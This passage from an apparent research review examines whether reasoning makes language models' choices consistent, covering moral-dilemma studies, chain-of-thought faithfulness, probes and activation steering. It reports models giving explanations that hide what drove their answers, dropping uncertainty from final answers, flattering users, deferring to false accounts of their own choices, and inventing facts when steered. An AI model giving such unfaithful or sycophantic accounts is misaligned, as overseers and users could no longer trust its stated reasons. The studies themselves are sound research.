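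Some of the benefit of reasoning came from a reminder of the rule. When the restatement opened with a sentence naming the moral norm at stake, OLMo-3's violations fell by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of reasoning. That share is very uncertain, with an interval from 18% to 64%.

In these scenarios, the rule-following option was nearly always also the less harmful one. In a separate set of 264 scenarios, following the rule meant waiting for a required approval while an absent third party suffered a loss that openly skipping the approval would have prevented. Reasoning made both models less likely to protect the third party, by 7.6 points for OLMo-3 and 5.0 for Llama. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose to protect the third party in 140 of 258 scenarios when forced to answer directly, and in 65 after its own reasoning. It switched directly between breaking the rule and following it in 44 cases,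 and 42 of those switches were towards following it. Reblitz-Richardson personally answered ten of the scenarios and chose to break the rule in nine.

When GPT-OSS clearly favoured either its old choice or its new, reasoned one in a separate judgment, it favoured the reasoned one in 25 of 31 cases. But the model had also reasoned before giving these judgments, and the judgments in the main experiment followed reasoning too. The results therefore show that reasoned actions agree with reasoned judgments, but not that the reasoned answer is better.

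### Stated values and actual advice

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) also tested whether models act on their values, and found nearly the opposite. The researchers gave models requests for advice and asked them to rate whether a good reply should encourage or discourage each of ten values, such as security, achievement and tradition. The models then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. A separate model identified the values the advice expressed, and the researchers scored how well these matched the ratings. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

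| Model | Direct reply | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models and increased it in the fourth, and all four differences were statistically significant on the same 500 scenarios. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation". GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as power and achievement that its advice left out.

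However, advice can omit a value without contradicting it. The score treats any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so advice that focuses on the two most important considerations loses points for every other value the model had chosen to encourage. Reasoning may simply have made the replies more selective. The study also had no control task of the same length.

The two studies' seemingly conflicting results may be compatible, perhaps because two answers agree more when the model reasons before both or before neither. Reblitz-Richardson's models reasoned before giving the judgment that served as the standard, and their actions came closer to it when they also reasoned before acting. Rakshit and colleagues' models apparently rated the values without written reasoning, and in three of four cases their direct replies matched the ratings better. A study could test this explanation by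 collecting both judgments and actions with and without reasoning.

### How much honesty, how much kindness

Many everyday moral choices are matters of degree. Someone asked about a friend's bad cake has to weigh honesty against kindness, and a consistent speaker would weigh them in roughly the same way each time. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, estimated these trade-offs with a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people.

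In each scenario, the speaker privately rates something between one and five stars and picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". If $s$ is the private rating and $u$ a phrase, the probability of choosing $u$ is proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}]\bigr).$$

The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that a listener who hears the phrase will infer the true rating. The social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the average rating the listener will infer, since a higher rating is nicer to hear. The third term, $U_{\text{pre}}$, rewards phrases that make the speaker appear to have a particular balance $\phi$ between pure kindness (0) and pure informativeness (1). The weights $\omega$ set the importance of each goal, and $\alpha$ determines how reliably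 the speaker picks the best phrase.

Some invented numbers show how the weights produce tact. Suppose the cake deserves one star, and leave out the third term.

| Phrase | Chance that the listener infers one star | Average rating inferred |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 60% | 1.5 |
| "not amazing" | 20% | 2.5 |
| "good" | 1% | 4.2 |

If the weights on information and kindness add up to 1, the best phrase is "bad" when the weight on information is above about 0.48 and "good" when it is below about 0.36. In between, the best phrase is "not amazing", which conveys only part of the truth.

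Murthy and colleagues found that $\phi$, which measures how much a speaker aims to appear informative, was higher in models that reasoned, by 0.23 at low reasoning effort and 0.21 at medium effort. The difference between the two levels was not significant. The weight on actually being informative rose in the Anthropic and OpenAI families, while no weight changed significantly in the Google family.

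These comparisons are between different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o answered without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini answered with it, so newer training could account for the shift towards bluntness. Only the comparison of low and medium reasoning effort kept the model the same. It showed no difference, though the higher setting may not have produced much more reasoning.

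Reasoning did not always favour honesty: when the prompt told a model to make someone feel good, the model gave more weight to flattery as reasoning increased, with the largest change between no reasoning and low effort. Reasoning may therefore strengthen the effect of whatever goal the prompt sets, which fits the earlier finding that thinking models act out a prompted emotion more reliably.

A speaker would be inconsistent if the weights differed from one cake to the next for no good reason, but a change in the weights is not inconsistent in itself. Murthy and colleagues pooled the scenarios to estimate one set of weights for each combination of model and prompt, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of inconsistency. Estimating the weights separately for cakes, poems and presentations, with reasoning on and off, would show whether reasoning makes the trade-off more consistent.

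### Reasons before and after a choice

Models also give different reasons depending on whether they write them before or after choosing. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. Each model answered five times with its reasons first and five times with its choice first.

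When one group was larger, the researchers measured how many of the extra lives the models saved. Always saving the larger group scores 100%, and flipping a coin would score about 50%. The models averaged 64% when they chose first and 79% when they reasoned first. Reasoning brought them closer to following a single rule, as it did with lotteries. Samway and colleagues suggest that models rely more on associations with the kinds of people involved when they choose first.

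When the models reasoned before choosing, they saved more lives, even though their reasons appealed less to outcomes. The researchers sorted the reasons into eight types concerned with outcomes, such as saving more lives, and eight concerned with duties, such as protecting the vulnerable. The share of outcome-based reasons exceeded the share of duty-based ones by 0.23 when the models wrote their reasons after the choice, and by 0.05 when they wrote them before it.

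How the reasons were categorized probably explains much of this. Treating everyone as morally equal counts as a duty-based reason, but it can also support saving more people, because if every life counts equally, five lives count for more than one. Models that gave this reason more often before choosing also tended to save more lives.

Across models, the reasons given before a choice correlated more strongly with the number of lives saved than the reasons given after it. This is some evidence that the later reasons are post-hoc rationalizations, but a correlation across models cannot show that the earlier reasons produced the choice.

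The two prompts differ in wording as well as order, which weakens the comparison. Models asked to fill in a "Decision" and then a "Scratchpad" usually wrote the scratchpad first anyway, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in the choice-first condition only. The choice of word therefore evidently affects what models do.

Samway and colleagues also compared six ordinary models, prompted to reason, with six counterparts trained to reason. In every pair, the model trained to reason saved more lives, with gains of 2 to 29 points. Two of the pairs differed only in whether a Qwen 3 model's thinking mode was on, and the gains there were 2 and 5 points. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from training. However, the Qwen models already saved at least 92% of the extra lives without thinking mode, which left little room for a gain.

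### Error or reconsideration?

A model's direct verdict can conflict with the one it gives after reasoning even if each way of answering is consistent on its own. Similarly, a person who changes their mind after an hour's thought may hold the new view firmly and apply it to every similar case. They would be inconsistent if they kept changing their mind every hour, however good each argument sounded.

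Asking again in the same words is the easiest check, but it mostly measures decisiveness. A better one is to rewrite the dilemma several ways and collect many answers to each version in both modes. If a share $p_i$ of answers to version $i$ and a share $p_j$ of answers to version $j$ give the new verdict, the chance that one answer to each will agree is

$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Suppose a model approves of an action in 40% of its direct answers and 95% of its reasoned answers, whichever version it is given. Agreement between versions rises from 52% to about 90%, and the change looks like a reconsideration. If reasoning moves approval only from 45% to 55%, agreement stays at about 50%. The majority verdict has changed, but the answers show no settled view in either mode.

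The rewritten versions need to change more than a few words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Minor edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, because the models' verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of dilemmas even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3%. Madur's models may have done so well on paraphrases partly because the paraphrases were easy.

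The layout of the prompt mattered even more. In a smaller sample, structured prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time when their layout differed, for example in where the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came first. A test of reasoning should therefore use the same layout with and without reasoning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also examined three models with extended thinking and describe the resulting gains in stability as limited.

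A model could pass a consistency test by approving of everything, so the test also needs versions in which a morally important fact changes. If a model concludes after reasoning that nobody may push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley, because that uses a person merely as a means, it should also reject killing a patient for their organs. It might reasonably answer differently if the stranger volunteered. If its verdict changes when morally relevant facts change and not otherwise, that is good evidence of a considered view.

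A model that reconsiders may still arrive at a bad view. GPT-OSS moved towards the written approval rule in 42 of 44 direct switches. A model that did this in every wording would pass the test for reconsideration, even though the third party would be worse off. The test can distinguish reconsideration from noise, but judging whether the model reconsidered well requires a moral argument.

Such a test would cost around $50, assuming the same prices as Madur's original 3,000 calls, which cost about $30. Madur's five models changed about 25 verdicts in total. Collecting 20 new answers to each of five versions in both modes would take 200 calls per changed verdict, or about 5,000 in all.

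## Whether the written reasoning causes the choice

Whether written reasoning can make a model's choices more consistent depends partly on whether it helps to produce them. For example, a model might lean towards one of two job applicants because that applicant is listed first, and then write about experience and references. If it would have argued for the first applicant whatever the files contained, the reasoning can't correct the bias. It makes the choice look principled, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that the order of the list influenced it.

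Reasoning overturns an initial leaning only if the text argues for the other option and the answer then follows the text. If the text opposes the leaning with probability $c$, and the answer follows such text with probability $f$, reasoning overturns the leaning with probability

$$c \times f.$$

A model could follow its written reasoning every time ($f = 1$) and still change only 2% of its choices, if that reasoning opposed its leaning only 2% of the time. So an answer can depend on the written reasoning even when that reasoning is a post-hoc rationalization.

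Two papers from 2023 started much of this research. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to bias a model's answer, and found that its explanation could leave out the source of the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or put mistakes in them, and found that models sometimes gave the same answer anyway. Both groups altered the prompt or the reasoning to get these results, but later researchers found similar behaviour with ordinary questions.

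### Yes to both questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether book A is longer than book B and whether book B is longer than book A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. The questions covered 29 kinds of fact, including film release dates, city areas and lake latitudes, and the researchers left out famous examples. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step first each time.

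A pair counted as contradictory only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or towards no across all questions of that kind, and its less accurate answer had to err in the same direction. For example, a model might say yes nine times out of ten to one question and eight times out of ten to its reverse. If yes is the right answer to the first question, the model's accuracy is 90% on that question and 20% on the other. A model that guessed would be right about half the time on both, so ordinary uncertainty rarely produces a contradictory pair.

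| Model | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking limit 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking limit 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

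All of these models are now several generations old. The rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the same weights with thinking on and off, but the model still wrote out its reasoning with thinking off, so neither setting shows how it answers directly. The results suggest that thinking mode produces fewer contradictions than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Thinking mode also did better in the studies of lotteries and pairwise facts.

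Raising Claude's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens produced slightly more contradictions, but the lower limit produced only two contradictory pairs, so the comparison rests on very few cases. The model failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions with the lower limit and 6.5% with the higher one. The researchers read the responses and found that the longer reasoning sometimes included made-up reasons for a yes or no where the shorter reasoning had ended with a statement that the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Across all models, response length had almost no correlation with contradiction (0.009). The correlation was higher within some models, at 0.22 for GPT-4o mini and 0.31 for two Llama models, but responses may also be longer when a model has less relevant knowledge.

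### How the arguments change

The written reasoning most often supported both answers by changing the facts. When asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually put the first book at more than 800 pages and the second at about 700, and answered yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it still put that book at 700 pages but put *The Great Hunt* at about 600, and again answered yes.

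Models also changed the standard of comparison between questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, because the river is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other cases the reasoning was correct until the last line, which gave the wrong answer.

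A language model classified the contradictory pairs. It labelled all of DeepSeek-R1's pairs and 99% of Qwen 32B's as having changed facts. For GPT-4o mini, it labelled 78% of pairs as having a changed line of argument and 51% as having changed facts. The categories overlap, and the researchers warn that their boundaries are imprecise.

Even when the stated facts change between two answers, the reasoning may still cause the choice. The wording of a question may affect which page count the model recalls, and the model may then base its answer on that number. In the median model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in 52% of contradictory pairs, and faulty recall could explain many of these. It can't explain the 18% in which the argument changed but the facts didn't.

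One case shows how a bias can change a model's answer by changing the facts it recalls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on almost always said yes both when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran* and when asked the reverse. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999. When the researchers asked only for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model gave years from 1987 to 2013, and with thinking off it said it had no information. If it had guessed the date independently of the question, the shares of yes answers to the two questions should have added up to about 100%. They were 100% and 92%, so the question must have influenced the guess. About a third of the thinking texts mentioned uncertainty about the dates, but none of the final answers did.

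Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias in Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. A simple formula based on the model's internal activations at one point in the prompt could account for about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly it leaned towards yes on different kinds of question. Similarly, Lehmann and colleagues observed that in many chains of thought, the model seemed to settle on an answer before retrieving any numbers.

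### Defending a choice the model did not make

An explanation written after a choice can't have caused that choice, but the choice can shape the explanation. If a model is almost equally likely to choose A or B and random sampling happens to produce B, the explanation will usually argue for B. Another try might have produced an equally fluent argument for A.

People can even give reasons for a choice they did not make. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) first tested this on 50 people who were comparing chatbot replies. On some trials, the page that asked for their reasons presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected. They noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply.

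Wu then gave 15 language models 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained why. Wu then thanked the model for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one reply unhelpful and repetitive, but described it as focused and clear after being told it had chosen that reply.

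These rates are not comparable with the human rate because the models' first answers were still in the conversation, whereas the people could not look back at theirs. A model may also accept a false account because it defers to the user, not because it failed to find its earlier choice. Deference was strong in a third version of the test, where the user described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. The median model gave way 91% of the time.

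Written reasons nevertheless helped some models stick to their choices. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 1.5% of cases when its first answer included reasons, and in 52% when it contained only a letter. Removing the reasons also raised acceptance significantly in three other models and lowered it in one, while six rejected nearly every false account either way. An explanation can make a model more consistent within a conversation by leaving a record of what it chose, even if the explanation had no part in the choice. This can't happen in most consistency tests, because they repeat their questions in a fresh conversation.

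Models were also more likely to accept the false account when their original preference was weak. Tests that use a model's explanation to confirm its preference are therefore least reliable when that preference is weak.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

Behaviour alone can't show when a model settled on an answer, so researchers also look for the answer in its activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the answer from the activations at one point in the text. They build one as follows:

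1. Run the model on many questions and record its final answers.
2. For each question, save the activations from one layer of the model at the last token before the reasoning begins. These form a list of numbers, $x$.
3. On part of the questions, find a list of weights $w$ for which the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ tends to be high when the model later answered yes and low when it answered no.
4. Test the formula on the remaining questions.

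A common score for probes is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen yes case a higher value than a randomly chosen no case. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes on five small chat models. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. For correct answers, the researchers also replaced the preceding reasoning with either three dots or a version edited to support the opposite answer. The table gives averages over the five models.

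| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Probe score before reasoning | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Logic | 10 points | 0.75 | 6% | 32% |
| Social acceptability | 0 points | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 9 points | 0.91 | 24% | 36% |

The questions about social acceptability are the closest of these to questions of value. The probe predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before they wrote any reasoning, and removing the reasoning changed hardly any answers. Contrary reasoning changed 18% of answers, which is an estimate of $f$. Even if a model's own reasoning opposed its leaning on one question in ten, that reasoning would change only about 2% of the model's answers.

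The results for anachronisms show that models can be argued out of answers they would reach without reasoning. The models rarely needed their reasoning, but they abandoned two-thirds of their correct answers when given text that argued for the opposite. They ordinarily keep these answers because their own reasoning seldom argues against them.

The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning also raised accuracy most. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work out these answers while they write. The small effect of removing the reasoning fits this interpretation less well. One possible explanation is that the models solve some of these puzzles in the single step before the answer, too late for the probe to detect.

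A high probe score doesn't prove that the model has decided. One social question was whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate. Anyone could predict the answer from the question, and a probe could do the same by detecting that the action sounds pleasant.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a more practical decision: whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They gave requests and lists of tools to two small models trained to reason, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B. Probes for the decision scored above 0.9 on two benchmarks before either model had written any reasoning. The scores dipped early in the reasoning and were close to 1 by the end. The probe's readings at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time. Two unrelated yes-or-no decisions would match about half the time, so this agreement is substantial,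 but reasoning may still have changed a minority of the decisions.

### Pushing the answer with steering

A probe shows only that activations predict an answer. To test whether they affect it, researchers change them while the model is running, which they call activation steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before reasoning over all the requests on which the model later called a tool ($\mu_+$) and over those on which it did not ($\mu_-$). The difference between these averages is a direction that separates the two decisions:

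$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

They then added a multiple of it to the activations,

$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

so that a positive $\alpha$ pushed the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushed it away. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 in each case.

| Model and benchmark | Changed to calling a tool | Changed to not calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, When2Call, thinking on | 62% | 49% |
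| Qwen3 4B, When2Call, thinking off | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL, thinking on | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL, thinking off | 27% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, though the lowest rate at this setting is 11%. A push of similar size in an unrelated direction changed no decisions, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general.

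The written reasoning usually supported the choice that the model was steered toward. In one example, a user asked Qwen3 4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was one for setting the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the user must want the volume tool, and it turned the volume up to 100.

Two language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on how to describe 161 of the decisions that changed to calling a tool. In 156 of these, the new reasoning included invented supporting facts or dismissed an obstacle it had mentioned. They also agreed on 88 decisions that changed to not calling a tool, and only 4 of those involved invented support. The rest mostly showed long hesitation, a change of direction partway through, or a fluent argument for the new decision.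 This difference makes sense, because justifying a tool that doesn't fit the request takes some invention, while a reason for caution is nearly always available. For example, one steered model declined to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton because the user had not named the state.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models often decide first and justify the decision afterwards, but their own comparison of thinking modes complicates this. If the written reasoning had no influence on the decision, steering should work about equally well with thinking on and off. At the strongest setting, steering changed more of Qwen3's decisions with thinking on than with it off in all four comparisons, and about twice as many or more in three. Steering may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision. Or it may have had more effect simply because it continued throughout the response,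 which was longer with thinking on. Switching steering off after the first token of reasoning would show how much the model's state before reasoning matters.

Cox and colleagues also steered models throughout the response. Their probe directions changed more answers than random directions of the same size, most clearly in the larger models, but strong steering in random directions could also make a model's answers close to guesses. A judge model classified the reasoning behind 200 of the wrong answers that steering produced. In 47 cases, false claims supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In 40 cases, the claims were true but the answer didn't follow from them, so the written reasoning can't have been how steering changed the answer. The largest group, 108 cases, had both faults. Much of the steered reasoning was therefore too confused even to rationalize the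 new answer.

Rationalization is harder to identify when a question is about values. When one steered model changed its verdict on "telling on people" from inappropriate to appropriate, it described the behaviour as whistleblowing. The judge counted this as a false claim, but a person who changed their mind about the same question might well give the same reason.

Steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in this study trained to reason. This was true even on anachronisms, where the probe predicted the model's answers well. Models trained to reason may rely more on what they write, or the steering method may not work on this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture required a different technique.

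### Easy questions and hard ones

How early a model settles on an answer depends a lot on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the chains of thought of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with a probe that combined the activations from all the text so far. They also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the text up to that point had revealed an answer.

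On a broad general-knowledge test, the probe and the interrupted model gave the eventual answer with high accuracy almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader of the text improved, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model may have chosen some of its science answers early as well.

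When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in its answer stayed above 90%. On a question about Python, by contrast, its written reasoning first supported an answer that was correct for Python 2, then changed partway through to account for the question specifying Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

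Backtracking or reconsidering in the written reasoning is a reasonable sign that the model's answer is still undecided. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. Such steps made up 2.0% of the total when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. But they did not reliably come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction of the answer, so a phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" doesn't reliably show when a model changes its answer.

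Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same general-knowledge questions, the full DeepSeek-R1's answers were readable far sooner than those of its smallest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore make more of their choices before they write anything. This would fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the largest models had few preference cycles without written reasoning.

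### What else a probe might detect

A chain of thought names the options as it discusses them, and just before a name appears, the activations must contain the information used to write it. A probe reading the activations at that point might detect the next name rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer, both at the point just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate.

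For Qwen3.5 4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, 87% and 24%. In the Qwen model's conclusions, the final answer could be predicted no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, but with 86% accuracy one token before.

Han and colleagues also replaced the model's activations before one name with those from before another. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. Evidently, the name a model is about to mention can change without changing its final choice, although the researchers describe this experiment as exploratory.

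The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on general-knowledge questions in thinking mode. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, even before it had named any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so they can't tell which difference caused the reversal. Difficulty is a plausible cause, since the logic puzzles required several steps and many of the general-knowledge questions required only recall.

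This objection applies mainly to probes placed in the middle of the reasoning. Cox's and Esakkiraja's probes read the activations before the reasoning began, when the next word was unlikely to be the answer. A more important concern for those early probes is that they may detect only the content of the question.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 8B, which followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a predictor given only the conversation text. The probe's score stayed near that level for most of the reasoning, then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end. The late score is less informative than the early one because the reasoning may already have stated a conclusion that the probe could detect.

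A text-only comparison would also be useful for tool calls, because some requests included no tools and a probe could predict many decisions just by detecting that.

Mendi and Bent's study also compares the same model weights with thinking on and off. With thinking off, the model spoke up at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 3% of the moments when it should have spoken. With thinking on, those rates were 23% and 58%. Its choices without thinking were far more uniform but nearly useless, because it spoke up almost every time, whether or not it should have.

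Not all of this change came from the content of the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions back towards the original ones. Mendi and Bent conclude that the content has a modest but reliable effect, and that experiments which only remove reasoning exaggerate this effect because they also disrupt the model's usual format.

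Training can also change when a model decides. After Mendi and Bent trained a copy of the model to give only its decision, a probe could predict that decision almost perfectly (0.997) before the copy wrote anything.

### When reasoning is likely to change a choice

Reasoning is most likely to change a choice when the model can't reach an answer in one step, as with multi-step logic or graduate-level science, and when its developers trained it to reason. It is least likely to do so when the model can recall the answer or already has a strong leaning. The evidence comes mostly from factual questions, logic puzzles and tool use. None of the probe or steering experiments described here tested lotteries, budgets or rankings of options by preference. The closest were questions about social acceptability, tested in small chat models. Wu tested preferences, but examined only what the models wrote.

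If the pattern carries over to preferences, it would help explain why reasoning made choices between lotteries more consistent but strengthened position bias in the choice between portfolios. Arithmetic can overturn a model's initial choice between lotteries, but there was little to calculate when choosing between the portfolios.

For questions of value, the best evidence that the content of the reasoning matters is Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, in which two small models broke rules less often after reasoning than after restating the facts. Samway and colleagues found that reasons given before a moral choice tracked it better than reasons given afterwards, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

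Even when reasoning causes a choice, it may not make choices more consistent. If a model's answer follows its reasoning, and its reasoning favors each of two jokes half the time, two tries will agree only half the time. If a model has a strong initial leaning and picks the same joke 95% of the time, its answers will match in about 90% of pairs of tries, even if its reasoning only rationalizes that leaning. Reasoning has the most influence when the choice is close, which is also when it could add the most noise.

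Swapping chains of thought between prompts would separate these possibilities. A researcher could collect a model's reasoning about two options in one order, then insert it into a prompt that shows them in the other order and let the model choose. If the choice follows the inserted text, the text influences the choice. If the reasoning written under each order also tends to favour whichever option came first, position bias influences the reasoning, which then influences the choice.

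## Longer reasoning and overthinking

Turning on a model's reasoning can have a different effect from making that reasoning longer. Most studies of overthinking compare long chains of thought with shorter ones, so they can show that a model reasoned for too long, but not that it would have done better by answering directly.

### Some reasoning and more reasoning

Some reasoning improves on none much more for hard problems than for simple ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with thinking mode off and on. On simple questions, thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 97.4% to 99.3% and Qwen3 8B's from 95.9% to 98.1%. On hard puzzles and competition mathematics, it raised Claude's accuracy from 32.1% to 58.3% and Qwen's from 14.0% to 47.7%. The benchmark includes only puzzles on which a small Qwen3 model with thinking on beat a large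 one with it off, so Qwen's gain on the hard problems is probably inflated.

Some reasoning also seems to make judgments more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models that compared pairs of answers became less consistent when told not to explain before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports average consistency of about 91% for thinking models and 85% for non-thinking ones when irrelevant features, such as extra length, could sway the verdict.

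Longer reasoning often adds little. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions they had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o4-mini produced over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed. On 1,200 decisions about when to stop, *Late but Valuable* (2026) found no detectable gain from raising effort from low to medium or from medium to high.

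The same distinction appears when a model must choose between honesty and deception. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the size of the reasoning budget had a negligible effect. Similarly, Kraishan found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can make the same mistake every time or a different one on each try. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities by splitting error into two parts:

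$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much single answers differ from that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, over all questions $i$:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

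It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if none of its error is systematic.

In a small example, a question has four options and A is right. Each answer is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the squared distance between two lists measures how far apart the answers are.

| How often the model gives each answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
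|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but the second spreads its mistakes over three options. The third model gives the same answer on repeated tries far more often than either, but it has the highest error-incoherence because almost none of its small remaining error is systematic. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers are unstable overall. The variance column is a more useful measure of overall instability, and in this version it equals the chance that two tries give different answers.

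Hägele and colleagues' main figures for multiple-choice questions use a related formula based on logarithms, but the squared-distance version produced similar patterns. Their leading models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one.

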